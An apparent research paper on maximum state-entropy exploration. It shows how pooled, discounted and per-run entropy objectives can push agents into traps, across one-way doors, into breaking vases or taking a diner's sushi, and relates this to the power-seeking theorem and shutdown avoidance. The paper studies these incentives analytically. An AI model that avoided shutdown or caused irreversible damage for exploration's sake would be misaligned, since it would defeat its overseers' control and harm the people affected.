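$$(t+H)\,\frac{M}{N+M} = H, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t = H\,\frac{N}{M}.$$

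With a horizon of 1,000 steps, 99 rooms and one cellar state, an agent that remembers its past visits enters the cellar after 99,000 steps. It stays there forever, although its plan covers only the next 1,000 steps. Remembering past visits is otherwise sensible. Mutti and colleagues count them when measuring the entropy an agent can still achieve, and the planner of Santos and colleagues tracks the occupancy accumulated so far. Both methods use a fixed weighting over the whole run, so the agent would keep to its original entry time instead of postponing it.

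Randomised plans are another problem. Under discounting, taking the door at step 458 and taking it with probability 1/9,801 at each step give the same occupancy, so a planner for pooled entropy has no reason to prefer either. A planner that ignores past visits and replans at every step will never take the door if it always picks the first plan, but is certain to take it eventually if it always picks the second. Lattimore and Hutter's result that geometric discounting leads to consistent plans doesn't apply, because it covers sums of rewards and entropy isn't one.

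A short horizon can also break the safeguard. Suppose there are 99 rooms and ten cellar states, and the agent looks ten steps ahead. Any plan that visits ten different states has a per-run entropy of $\log 10$, including one that takes the door immediately and then visits nine cellar states. An agent that picks at random among equally good plans will eventually pick one that starts with the door. If the region behind the door is very large compared with the starting region, even a fresh plan may start this way.

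### The case against discounting in exploration

Adamczyk and colleagues object to discounting in exploration mainly because of the timescale it imposes. A state that takes at least $k$ steps to reach can receive a share of at most $\gamma^k$ of the discounted visits. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a state 500 steps away, the limit is 0.66%, even if the agent goes straight there and never leaves. In an environment with 100 states, an even spread would require 1% for each state, so it is impossible.

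They also object that discounting changes what the agent maximises. The agent spreads out its discounted occupancy, while the designer may want an even distribution over the long run, and they note that discounted methods can't easily compute that distribution. *SEMDICE*, by contrast, develops its method for discounted occupancy and treats the undiscounted case as an easy extension.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested their undiscounted method on small deterministic grids, where it reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations than the alternatives, which included discounted methods with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.99 and an undiscounted one. The new method also updates its policy differently from all of them, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than against discounting.

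Traps strengthen their case against discounting, though they don't discuss this because they assume that every state can be reached from every other. Discounting gives too little weight to distant states, and for the same reason it gives too little weight to the endless time after the agent is trapped. With per-run entropy, removing the discount restores the proof that the agent stays out of an avoidable trap. But long-run entropy is then the same for an agent that sits in one room for its first billion steps before exploring as for one that explores from the beginning.

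## Averaging over runs before the entropy is taken

The proof that an agent with unlimited time stays out of an avoidable trap uses per-run entropy, which is zero for a run that ends in a one-state trap. Most methods instead maximise pooled entropy, the entropy of the state distribution averaged over runs, which Mutti and colleagues describe as the objective of the work before theirs. This step of the proof doesn't apply to pooled entropy. If half the runs end in one single-state trap and half in another, the averaged distribution covers two states, so its entropy is above zero even though each agent is stuck in one state.

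### Many traps count as coverage

To see how large this effect can get, replace the cellar with $K$ separate pits, each a single absorbing state. The one-way door drops the agent into one of the pits at random, and time is unlimited. Let $p$ be the probability that a run ends in a pit. If the agent spreads its time evenly over the $N$ rooms in the other runs, each room has a share of $(1-p)/N$ and each pit a share of $p/K$. The two entropies are then

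$$H_{\text{pooled}} = (1-p)\log N + p\log K + h(p), \qquad H_{\text{per-run}} = (1-p)\log N,$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The extra terms in the pooled entropy are the uncertainty about whether a run ends in a pit, $h(p)$, and the uncertainty about which pit it is, $p \log K$. No single agent experiences either as variety.

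Pooled entropy is highest when all $N+K$ states have the same share, which means

$$p = \frac{K}{N+K}.$$

The share of runs that end in capture is 1% with 99 rooms and one pit, and 99% with ten rooms and 990 pits. In the second case the pooled entropy is $\log 1000 \approx 6.908$, which is the maximum for 1000 states and three times the 2.303 of an agent that stays out of the pits, while the per-run entropy is 0.023. If a thousand drones followed this policy, about 990 would crash, each at a random one of the 990 crash sites, and about ten would keep flying.

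The result is the same if the pits are connected, because pooled entropy depends only on each state's share of the visits. A region of 990 states that the agent can move around in but not leave gives the same 99%.

If a laboratory simulates a thousand drones and merges their data, the data cover all 1,000 states, but a laboratory that flies one real drone with the same policy has a 99% chance of losing it.

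### Policies without a clock or a memory

To reach the pooled optimum, the agent has to take the door in some runs and never in others. A policy that depends only on the current state usually can't do this, but one that also depends on the time step can, by taking the door with probability $p$ at the first step and never afterwards. Santos and colleagues note the general problem in a footnote, and allow policies to change with time when they optimise long-run averages in environments where runs can end in separate sets of states.

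Suppose the policy depends only on the current room, and the agent keeps returning to every room while it is free. If it takes the door with positive probability in any room, it eventually falls into a pit. So it can either stay out of the pits forever and score $\log N$, or accept certain capture and score up to $\log K$, which is higher when $K > N$. With 99 rooms and one pit, restricting the policy in this way makes the agent avoid the pit entirely. With ten rooms and 990 pits, the same restriction raises the probability of capture from 99% to 100%.

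An agent that doesn't need to return to every room can avoid this. If all runs start in the same room, the agent can either take the door there or move on to the other rooms and never come back. It can then spread its runs over $N-1$ rooms and $K$ pits, for a score of $\log(N-1+K)$. For ten rooms and 990 pits, this score is 6.907, slightly above the 6.898 of certain capture, and 99.1% of runs end in a pit.

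### Random capture in published examples

Hazan and colleagues give an example in which the best policies all end in random absorption. They use this environment, which has six states and two actions, to show that entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so averaging two good policies can give a worse one. According to the proof, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted occupancy under any policy approaches the distribution over states at the second step. This can only be true if the agent never leaves the state it has reached by then, so the three final states must be absorbing.

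The proof then compares two policies with their average. Its argument for the average policy having lower entropy is that the policy's distribution over the final states isn't uniform. This only follows if the other two policies' distributions are uniform, so each of those two has a pooled entropy of $\log 3 \approx 1.099$ in the limit, although each run ends in a single state and has zero entropy.

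In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, the agent begins in a start state and has two actions. One is a test, which leads to one of two absorbing states depending on an unknown fact about the environment. The other leads to either absorbing state with probability 1/2. If the agent chooses the test with probability $p$, the discounted occupancy of the start state is $1-\gamma$, and the absorbing states get $\gamma(1+p)/2$ and $\gamma(1-p)/2$. The pooled entropy is therefore

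$$h(\gamma) + \gamma\, h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at $p = 0$, where the agent always makes the random choice. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the optimum is 0.742, but the entropy within any one run is 0.056, whichever action the agent takes. More than nine tenths of the score comes from differences between runs.

Santos and colleagues use almost the same environment, with a start state and two absorbing states, to prove that the number of runs matters. Their objective in this proof is the sum of the squared shares, which is low when coverage is even. With unlimited time, an agent that picks an absorbing state by a fair coin flip has a value of 1/2 when its runs are pooled, the best possible for two states, but each run taken alone has a value of 1, the worst possible.

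The agent can't avoid capture in any of the three examples, so they don't show whether pooling also makes an agent enter traps it could avoid. If the agent of Viteri and colleagues could also wait in the start state for as long as it liked, it would have one safe state and two traps. With unlimited time and no discounting, two thirds of all runs would then end in a trap at the pooled optimum.

### The same occupancy with different chances of survival

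Pooled entropy is a function of the occupancy alone, and the occupancy doesn't determine how many runs end in capture. Take 99 rooms, one pit and a discount factor of 0.99. To cover all 100 states evenly, the pit needs a discounted share of 1%, and an agent can produce this share in at least three ways:

- It takes the door at the first step in one run out of 99, and never in the others. The pit then has a share of 0.99 in those runs, or 1% overall.
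- It enters the pit at about step 458 in every run.
- It takes the door with probability 1/9,801 at every step.

The last two are the policies with and without a clock from the discussion of discounting. The table compares all three with an agent that stays out, assuming the agent spreads its time over the rooms as evenly as it can within each run.

| Policy | Runs that end in capture | Pooled entropy, discounted | Per-run entropy, discounted | Per-run entropy, long-run average |
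|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once in 1 of 99 runs | 1% | 4.605 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Enter at about step 458 | 100% | 4.605 | 4.605 | 0 |
| Enter with probability 1/9,801 per step | 100% | 4.605 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Never enter | 0% | 4.595 | 4.595 | 4.595 |

An engineer who knows only the occupancy therefore can't tell whether a policy loses one machine in a hundred or all of them. The policy the agent ends up with depends on the search method. Restricting the search to policies without a clock or memory doesn't lower the maximum discounted entropy, but the search then can't find the policy that spares 99% of the machines unless it can use some rooms as gates.

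The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues has a different bias. It builds a collection of policies, and at the start of each run it draws one at random and follows it throughout. To add a policy, it computes the collection's current occupancy, gives less-visited states higher rewards, and uses a planner to find the best policy under those rewards. In the running example, the best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If that state is the pit, the new policy takes the door at once. Otherwise it goes to one room and never leaves.

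The finished collection can therefore come close to a pooled entropy of $\log 100$ even though each of its policies spends nearly the whole run in one state. About 1% of runs end in the pit. In the others, the agent stays in a room it could leave at any time, and its per-run entropy is at most 0.056, no higher than in the pit. Pooled entropy doesn't distinguish between an agent that can't leave a state and one that merely doesn't, and it doesn't penalise either.

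Taking the entropy within each run ranks the safe policy first only in the last column of the table, where time isn't discounted, so it isn't enough by itself.

### How many runs it takes

Santos and colleagues define an objective that averages the time shares over any number $n$ of independent runs before taking the entropy. With $n = 1$ this is per-run entropy, and as $n$ grows it approaches pooled entropy. They trace the distinction between observed and expected averages to a 1970 book by Derman. Later work on finite horizons mistakenly suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long.

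We can work out where on this scale the agent starts to accept capture. Suppose time is unlimited, there are $N$ rooms and one pit, and exactly one of the $n$ runs ends in the pit. Compared with $n$ safe runs, the entropy changes by

$$h\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right) - \frac{1}{n}\log N.$$

If this change is negative, further captures only lower the entropy more, so the best policy has no risk of capture. If it is positive, some risk is better than none. The change turns positive at $n = 37$ with 99 rooms and at $n = 5$ with ten rooms. For large $N$ the threshold is about $N/e$, a little over a third of the number of rooms.

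So capture can raise an agent's score even when the number of runs is finite. This matters in practice because, as Mutti and colleagues point out, working methods compute the entropy over a finite batch of experience. In an environment with 99 rooms, an agent scored on batches of 20 very long runs would have no reason to enter the pit, but it would have one if the batches contained 50. Engineers usually choose the batch size for statistical or computational reasons, and few would expect it to affect how many machines they lose.

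For long-run averages, Santos and colleagues prove that the number of runs makes no difference in unichain environments. It can matter in multichain environments, the only class with avoidable traps. They also derive a lower bound on the gap between the two objectives. The bound grows with the uncertainty about where a run will end up and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

In one experiment, they add a little noise to their examples so that the agent can get from any state to any other. With long-run averages, the gap between the objectives then disappears in every example. This is not reassuring, because the objectives agree here as a result of per-run entropy losing its advantage. Once the agent can escape from every state, however rarely, a maximiser of long-run per-run entropy also enters the nearly absorbing ones.

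### Per-run entropy as a repair

Under per-run entropy with unlimited, undiscounted time, the agent no longer has any incentive to enter the 990 pits in the earlier example, because choosing among them at random adds nothing to the entropy of any single run.

Maximising per-run entropy takes more computation than maximising pooled entropy. Mutti and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state once. To maximise pooled entropy, it can choose left or right at random each time it is in the middle. Some runs then cover the same room twice and miss the other, but the average over runs is even. An agent that maximises per-run entropy has to remember which room it has already visited.

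They prove that for a finite horizon, a deterministic policy with memory is enough to achieve the highest per-run entropy. Randomising between capture and exploration therefore never has value in itself, although it can when runs are pooled. But they also prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in all environments is unlikely to exist. They suggest approximations, such as remembering only the last few steps, summarising the history in a recurrent neural network, or searching a tree of possible futures before each action.

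Staying out of traps may be easier than this result suggests. In the running example with unlimited time, the best policy needs no memory, because the agent only has to pick its next room at random and never take the door. The hard part is covering many states evenly in a limited number of steps.

The method of Jain and colleagues is a partial repair of this kind. At each step it adds the agent's actual visits so far to its expected visits for the rest of the run, and chooses the action that gives the total the highest entropy. The past visits come from a single run, so other runs can't compensate for states that run missed. The expected visits are still averaged over possible futures, but if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, there is only one future and the total is the exact distribution for that run. A captured agent's earlier visits still count toward the total, and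 runs are finite, so an agent that plans perfectly would still enter the pit near the end.

### Rewarding the entropy of future visits

*Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) proposes an objective that depends only on future visits. At every step, the agent is rewarded for how evenly it is expected to spread its discounted visits from that point on. The reward is the negative relative entropy between the distribution of those visits and a target distribution. If the target is uniform over 100 states, the reward equals the entropy of the future visits minus $\log 100$.

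A captured agent stays in one state, so its reward is $-4.605$ at every step, compared with about $-0.01$ for an agent that moves among the 99 rooms and never takes the door. Earlier exploration doesn't reduce this penalty, so the agent no longer gains by covering the rooms first and entering the pit last. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the constant $\log 100$ left out, entering at step 458 scores about 4.48 on average, while staying out scores about 4.59. Discounted per-run entropy ranks these two policies in the opposite order.

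The repair is still incomplete, because the expected visits are an average over all the futures that could follow from the current state. Suppose the agent takes the door with the same small probability in every room, and let $x$ be the pit's discounted share. Only the steps in the rooms earn any entropy, and from each room the expected future contains the pit with a share of about $x$. The score is therefore approximately

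$$(1-x)\,\big[\,h(x) + (1-x)\log N\,\big].$$

This is highest at $x \approx 1/N^2$, whereas pooled entropy is highest at $x = 1/(N+1)$. With 99 rooms, the pit's share falls from 1% to about 0.01%, and the average time before capture rises from 9,801 steps to about a million. The agent gains only about 0.0001 nats by risking the pit, so an approximate learner might well miss the gain, but the exact optimum still doesn't avoid the pit completely.

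In experiments, Bolland and colleagues find that their objective often improves coverage within individual runs but gives slightly worse coverage on average over runs. That is the trade-off one would want for an agent that has only one run. They also show that their objective and the pooled one agree as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided a single stationary distribution exists. In the running example, a policy that never takes the door has no such distribution, because an agent in either the rooms or the pit stays there.

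### Captured agents with idle actions

How much a captured agent loses also depends on whether the objective counts actions. Bolland and colleagues apply their reward to "features", which the designer can define from states, actions or both. A robot at the bottom of a pit may still be able to send its motors commands that have no effect. If it picks evenly among $a$ such idle actions, the entropy over pairs of states and actions is $\log a$ instead of zero, which is 2.996 for 20 actions.

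Often this makes little difference. If the same $a$ actions are available everywhere and nearly all of them are safe, a free agent scores about $\log N + \log a$, so capture still lowers its score by about $\log N$. The problem arises when only a few actions keep the agent free. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge with five positions, and in each position only two of its 20 commands keep it from falling. While it stays on the ledge, it can use ten pairs of position and command, for an entropy of at most $\log 10 \approx 2.303$. At the bottom it can use all 20 commands, for an entropy of up to $\log 20 \approx 2.996$.

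A maximiser of this entropy would step off the ledge, even with unlimited time and with the entropy taken separately in each run. In general, falling gives the higher entropy whenever there are more idle actions than safe state-action pairs. If the designer counts only states, staying on the ledge gives the higher entropy, $\log 5 \approx 1.609$ compared with zero at the bottom.

Viteri and colleagues give an example, using DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), in which actions that have no effect contribute to the optimum. In DIAYN, an agent learns several "skills" and earns one reward if an observer can tell from its state which skill it is using, and another for the entropy of its actions. In the example, every first action leads to an absorbing state. One optimal solution sends each of two skills to its own absorbing state, where the agent stays permanently and picks evenly among three actions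 that no longer have any effect. It receives the highest possible reward for distinct skills, $\log 2$, and the highest possible action entropy, $\log 3$.

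## One-way doors into larger regions

An agent that maximizes per-run entropy over unlimited time avoids a trap only because the trap is small compared with the region the agent would leave behind. If a one-way door leads to a region larger than the starting one, the agent still can't return, but it has more states to spread its time over.

The bound from the proof about traps, $p\log M + (1-p)\log N$ for a crossing probability of $p$, also applies here. If $M$ is larger than $N$, the bound is highest at $p = 1$, so the agent crosses. If $M$ is smaller, it is highest at $p = 0$, so the agent stays. If the regions are the same size, $p$ makes no difference.

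With 100 rooms, the agent stays for ever if there are 99 states behind the door, and leaves for ever if there are 101. In leaving, it gives up a hundred rooms for a net gain of one state, which is worth about 0.01 nats. (An approximate maximiser might not bother.)

This size rule holds only for per-run entropy with unlimited time. The table shows the best behaviour for $N = 100$ under four versions of the objective. With a deadline or discounting, the agent crosses when the remaining weight of the run matches the far region's share of all states. With pooled entropy and unlimited time, the fraction of runs that cross equals that share.

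| States behind the door ($M$) | Crossing step, $T = 10{,}000$ | Crossing step, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Unlimited time, per-run entropy | Unlimited time, pooled entropy: runs that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,901 | 459 | never crosses | 1/101 |
| 50 | 6,667 | 109 | never crosses | 1/3 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10 | crosses | 9/10 |

With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent always crosses to the far region, and its size $M$ affects only when. For $M = 50$, the agent leaves a hundred rooms for fifty states with a third of the run left. Pooled entropy has no threshold at $M = N$ either. A third of the runs end in the smaller far region when $M = 50$, and a tenth stay in the smaller starting region when $M = 900$.

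The crossing steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ are for pooled entropy, and the last is a poor guide to a single run because an agent can't visit a hundred rooms in ten steps. At this discount factor, no single run can score more than about 5.60, the entropy of visiting 270 states equally. With 900 states behind the door, an agent can get almost exactly that score by avoiding repeated states for as long as possible, and it can cross at any point in the first hundred steps.

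### What irreversibility costs

To isolate the effect of irreversibility, we can compare the one-way door with a door that works in both directions. An agent with a two-way door can spread its time over all $N+M$ states indefinitely, so its long-run per-run entropy is $\log(N+M)$. With a one-way door, the best it can do is $\log\max(N,M)$. The difference is

$$\log(N+M) - \log\max(N,M) = \log\left(1+\frac{\min(N,M)}{\max(N,M)}\right) \le \log 2.$$

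So irreversibility never lowers the maximum entropy by more than 0.693 nats, or one bit, and the loss is that large only if the two regions are the same size. For the three rows of the table, the loss is 0.010, 0.405 and 0.105 nats. The absolute number of states doesn't affect the loss. If each region has a million states, the one-way door puts a million states permanently out of reach, and the maximum entropy falls from 14.51 to 13.82 nats.

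The agent also incurs this loss whether it crosses or stays, because it must give up one of the regions either way, so the loss does not deter crossing. With a finite horizon or pooled entropy, the loss disappears. The agent can then reach $\log(N+M)$ (apart from rounding) even through a one-way door, and the door's direction only determines the order in which it visits the regions. Since the objective depends only on the share of time spent in each state, losing the way back adds no separate penalty.

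The objective can still favour a reversible route if there is one. Suppose an ordinary corridor connects the $N$ rooms to $K$ further rooms, so the agent can move back and forth among $N+K$ states. With unlimited time and per-run entropy, it then uses the one-way door only if $M$ exceeds $N+K$, so the corridor keeps it from leaving only by adding states. With 100 rooms on each side of the corridor, the agent is indifferent between staying and leaving if the door leads to 200 states, and it leaves if the door leads to 201.

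### Several regions

An environment may have many one-way doors, and its regions may be less well connected than the rooms in the running example. We can describe such environments using end components, a concept from probabilistic verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether systems with random behaviour meet their specifications. An end component is a set of states, together with a selection of permitted actions in each state, such that the permitted actions never take the agent out of the set and are enough to get it from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if it isn't part of a larger one.

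The running example has two maximal end components: the $N$ rooms with every action except the door, and the region behind the door. The rooms qualify even though the agent can leave them, because it can also choose to stay. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) calls a maximal end component a leaf if the agent can't reach any state outside it, so the region behind the door is a leaf. The paper also notes that an agent in an end component can visit everything in it with probability 1 and stay there for ever.

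Conversely, a lemma in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) shows that under any strategy, even one that uses the agent's whole history, the states the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Almost every run therefore settles in a single maximal end component, so runs can be grouped by the component they settle in, as *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out.

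For state entropy, this gives a general form of the size rule, because the time before a run settles doesn't count in the long run. Let $h(C)$ be the highest entropy the agent can attain within a component $C$. The best a policy can do is then

$$\sum_C \Pr(\text{the run settles in } C)\; h(C).$$

If the agent can reach each component with certainty, it goes to the one with the highest $h(C)$ and stays there. Otherwise it maximises the expected $h(C)$ of the component it ends up in. We can therefore solve the entropy problem in two easier steps, first finding the most even spread within each component, then treating the values $h(C)$ as fixed rewards in an ordinary planning problem. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses end components in a similar way for rewards, to reduce a process to its essential long-run behaviour. Computing the maximal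 end components takes polynomial time, so a designer who knows the environment could work out in advance where the agent will end up.

In the running example $h(C)$ is the logarithm of the number of states, but in general it also depends on how the states are connected. Suppose the door leads to a hub with 899 side rooms, and the agent must move at every step and can leave a side room only by returning to the hub. It then spends half its time in the hub, and its entropy is at most $\log 2 + \tfrac12\log 899 \approx 4.094$, the same as visiting about 60 states equally often. An agent that already has 100 well-connected rooms therefore doesn't go through the door, although the region behind it has nine times as many states.

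The closest published method maximises the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty per step, rather than state entropy. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) considers a robot that has to complete a task while moving so unpredictably that an attacker can't anticipate its path. The method sorts the maximal end components into levels. Components at the lowest level have no exits to other components, and those at each higher level lead only to lower ones. The algorithm solves a convex optimisation problem within the components and a linear one to decide how the robot should move down the levels. Entropy rate and state entropy can favour different regions. A one-way circuit through 900 rooms allows a state entropy of $\log 900$, but its entropy rate is zero because every step is predictable.

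Verification research, like the theory of exploration, has often assumed that difficult structure is absent. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier algorithms that required the whole system to be strongly connected, or to have no end components except trivial ones. The paper's own method works without such assumptions.

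### A chain of larger and larger regions

Suppose ten regions in a row have 100, 101, 102 and so on up to 109 states, and a one-way door leads from each region to the next. An agent that maximizes per-run entropy over unlimited time goes through all nine doors and stays in the last region. It gives up 936 of the 1,045 states to raise its entropy from 4.605 to 4.691.

Two-way doors would have allowed an entropy of 6.952, so here irreversibility lowers it by 2.26 nats, or more than three bits. The one-bit limit on the loss applies to a single door between two regions. For $k$ regions the limit is $\log k$, and the agent loses that much if all the regions are the same size. But if each region is at least twice as large as the one before, the regions left behind have fewer states in total than the current one, and the loss stays below one bit however long the chain is.

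The agent will pass through a smaller region to reach a larger one. If the regions have 100, 50 and 900 states in that order, it goes through the middle one, because any finite time there has no weight in the long run. A planner that looks only one door ahead would stay in the first region. With a finite horizon, the agent visits every region in the chain and divides its time in proportion to their sizes. In a run of 10,450 steps through the ten regions, it would leave the first after 1,000 steps and the second after another 1,010, so that each state gets ten visits.

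If the chain of regions never ends, there is no best policy. An agent that settles in one region could have done better by settling in the next. If it never settles, its share of time in each state tends to zero, so there is no long-run distribution whose entropy we could measure. We could instead measure the entropy of its visits so far as the run gets longer. That entropy grows without limit if the agent stays in each region long enough to even out its visits, even though it permanently loses every region it leaves.

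### When the far side is uncertain

So far the agent has known what is behind the door. Now suppose that it leads to a region of $M_1$ states with probability $p$ and to a region of $M_2$ states otherwise, and that the agent finds out which only after crossing. With unlimited time and per-run entropy, it crosses if

$$p\log M_1 + (1-p)\log M_2 > \log N, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M_1^{\,p}\,M_2^{\,1-p} > N.$$

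The agent compares the starting region with the weighted geometric mean of the two possible regions, which is lower than their ordinary average. If the door leads to a one-state trap or a large region with equal probability, an agent with 100 rooms crosses only if the large region has more than 10,000 states. If the chance of the large region is only 10%, it needs more than $10^{20}$. (The bridge over the ravine is the special case in which $M_2 = 1$.)

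This caution is real, but it comes from the logarithm and depends on the number of states, not on whether the agent can return. The same agent would accept an even chance of 50 or 201 states, although both outcomes are equally irreversible.

The loss can also exceed the one-bit limit when the agent doesn't know what is behind the door. Suppose the region there has either one state or 5,000, with equal probability. The agent stays in its 100 rooms and scores 4.605. If it could see the region first, it would cross only when there were 5,000 states, for an average of 6.561. A two-way door would allow an average of 6.576. Nearly all of the 1.97-nat loss therefore comes from having to decide without seeing the region.

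An agent that maximises pooled entropy is much less careful than one that maximises per-run entropy. For example, a door might lead to either a one-state trap or a region of 10,000 states, with equal odds drawn afresh in each run. If the agent has 100 rooms on its side of the door, crossing and staying give the same expected per-run entropy. Pooled entropy is highest when the agent crosses in two thirds of runs, so a third of all runs end in the trap.

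### Why reward maximisers also tend towards larger regions

A similar result exists for agents that maximise ordinary rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked where such an agent is likely to end up if we don't know its reward function. They described each possible long-run outcome by the share of time the agent spends in each state, under a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. An agent that maximises its average reward picks the outcome with the highest reward per step.

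Their theorem compares two sets of outcomes, $D$ and $D'$, that the agent can reach from the same state. It makes two assumptions:

- $D$ contains a copy of $D'$. This means that by swapping the labels of some pairs of states, we can turn every outcome in $D'$ into an outcome in $D$.
- The outcomes in $D$ and $D'$ share no states with any other outcome that could be the unique optimum for some reward function.

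Under these assumptions, most reward functions favour $D$ at least as much as $D'$. "Most" has a specific meaning here. Take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. Among these, at least as many favour $D$ over $D'$ as the other way round. (The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions.)

In the running example, the agent can stay in any state, so a reward maximiser can go to the state with the highest reward and remain there. Turner and colleagues note that alternating between two such states is never strictly better than staying in one of them. If $M$ exceeds $N$, the outcomes behind the door contain a copy of the outcomes in the rooms, so under most reward functions the agent goes through the door. If no two states have the same reward, the highest-reward state is behind the door in exactly $M/(N+M)$ of all reassignments.

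These are the fractions in the pooled column of the table. If we give each agent in a large population a different reassignment of the same rewards, each one goes to the state with its highest reward and stays there. Together the agents cover all $N+M$ states evenly, so the population has the highest possible pooled entropy, while each agent's entropy is zero.

A reward maximiser therefore goes to larger regions because its favourite state is more likely to be there, whereas a state-entropy maximiser goes because it will spread its time across the whole region. The theorem doesn't cover state entropy, since average reward is a weighted sum of the time shares and entropy isn't. But relabelling the states doesn't change the entropy, so if $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, the highest entropy attainable in $D$ is at least as high as in $D'$, and the theorem's qualifier "most" is unnecessary for this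 objective.

The size rule also applies where neither region contains a copy of the other, as with the 100 rooms and the hub with 899 side rooms. The theorem doesn't apply to that pair. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make the copying condition hard to satisfy.

With discounting, the two kinds of agent differ even more. A reward maximiser whose highest-reward state is one of the rooms never takes the door, whatever the discount factor. A maximiser of discounted state entropy takes it even if it leads to a single absorbing state. This difference matters for shutdown, which models often represent as a state with no exit. Turner and colleagues expect average-reward maximisers to generally prevent their own deactivation if they can. An agent that maximises per-run state entropy over unlimited time would also avoid such a state, but one with a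 deadline would enter it just before the end.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that reassigning rewards reveals little about how any particular agent will behave. An agent maximises the rewards it has, and training may make most of the reassignments very unlikely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the analysis to agents that choose at random or learn from experience, but they still don't start from one known objective. The size rule starts from one known objective, so Thorstad's objection doesn't affect it.

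In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large region that the agent can never leave, though it can move between any two states inside it. The states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions lead the agent into it. Thorstad argues that if agents really would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that the states are much alike and value them similarly, he argues, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

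A state-entropy agent can't take the second option, because its objective weights all states equally, however similar they are. With unlimited time and per-run entropy, it would enter Dreamland if Dreamland had even one more state than the best-connected alternative of $N$ rooms, and it would never leave.

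## Irreversible changes that add states, and what counts as a state

After a one-way expansion, the agent can still do everything it could do before and can also reach new states, so it loses only the world as it was before the change. The size rule for separate regions still applies, and here it nearly always favours the change.

### Breaking a vase

Suppose a robot can stand in any of 100 positions in a room with a vase. While the vase is whole, the state is the robot's position, so there are 100 states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can push the shards into any of 50 arrangements and still stand in any position, so there are 5,000 states after the break. The robot can move freely among the states before the break and among those after it, but it can't repair the vase.

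Over unlimited time, the highest per-run entropy is $\log 100 \approx 4.605$ with the vase whole and $\log 5000 \approx 8.517$ with it broken, so a maximiser breaks it in every run. The long-run average doesn't determine when, because no finite delay lowers it. With a deadline, a robot that spreads its time evenly over all 5,100 states spends about 2% of it in the 100 intact states, so in a run of 10,200 steps it breaks the vase after 200. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, it breaks the vase at about step 2.

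If the robot could repair the vase, the maximum entropy would be $\log 5100 \approx 8.537$ nats. It is 0.02 nats lower because the damage is permanent, but the damage itself raises it by 3.91 nats.

In general, breaking the vase raises the maximum entropy by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of possible arrangements of the shards, so the robot gains from breaking it whenever $k$ is at least 2. If the shards stay where they fall, $k$ is 1 and the robot is indifferent. It leaves the vase alone only if those fixed shards would also block some of its 100 positions, since blocking even one leaves 99 states.

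Suppose the intact vase can also be moved and can stand in any of ten places. If it breaks into three shards that can each lie in any of those places, the number of arrangements rises from 10 to 1,000. Most objects have more arrangements in pieces than whole, so the objective favours taking things apart.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) criticises penalties for irreversible change that are as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. State entropy increases with the number of broken vases, so maximising it rewards the robot for breaking more of them. If the shards of each broken vase have 50 possible arrangements, each vase the robot breaks adds 3.91 nats.

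The objective sometimes favours avoiding damage. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The agent can reach more states if the box is movable, so a maximiser of per-run entropy with unlimited time would keep it out of the corner. The same incentive can also make the agent interfere with people. In another environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. If the agent could carry the dish around, it could reach more states with the sushi uneaten, so it would take the dish away.

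### A key with the same numbers

Now the robot is on one floor of a building, with 100 rooms and a locked lift. It finds the key and unlocks the lift, which nobody can lock again. The robot can then reach 50 floors of 100 rooms each, including its own. There are again 100 states before the change and 5,000 after it, and the robot can never return to the 100 states in which the lift is locked.

If we match each floor with an arrangement of shards and each room with a position, the two environments have the same transitions. Relabelling states doesn't change the entropy, so every policy has the same entropy in both. An agent that unlocks the lift because this raises its state entropy would also break the vase.

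Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Their agent receives a task reward minus a penalty for side effects. It walks around the vase because breaking the vase would save only a little time, but it breaks the eggs because the omelette earns a large reward. A state-entropy agent has no task reward to distinguish the two cases.

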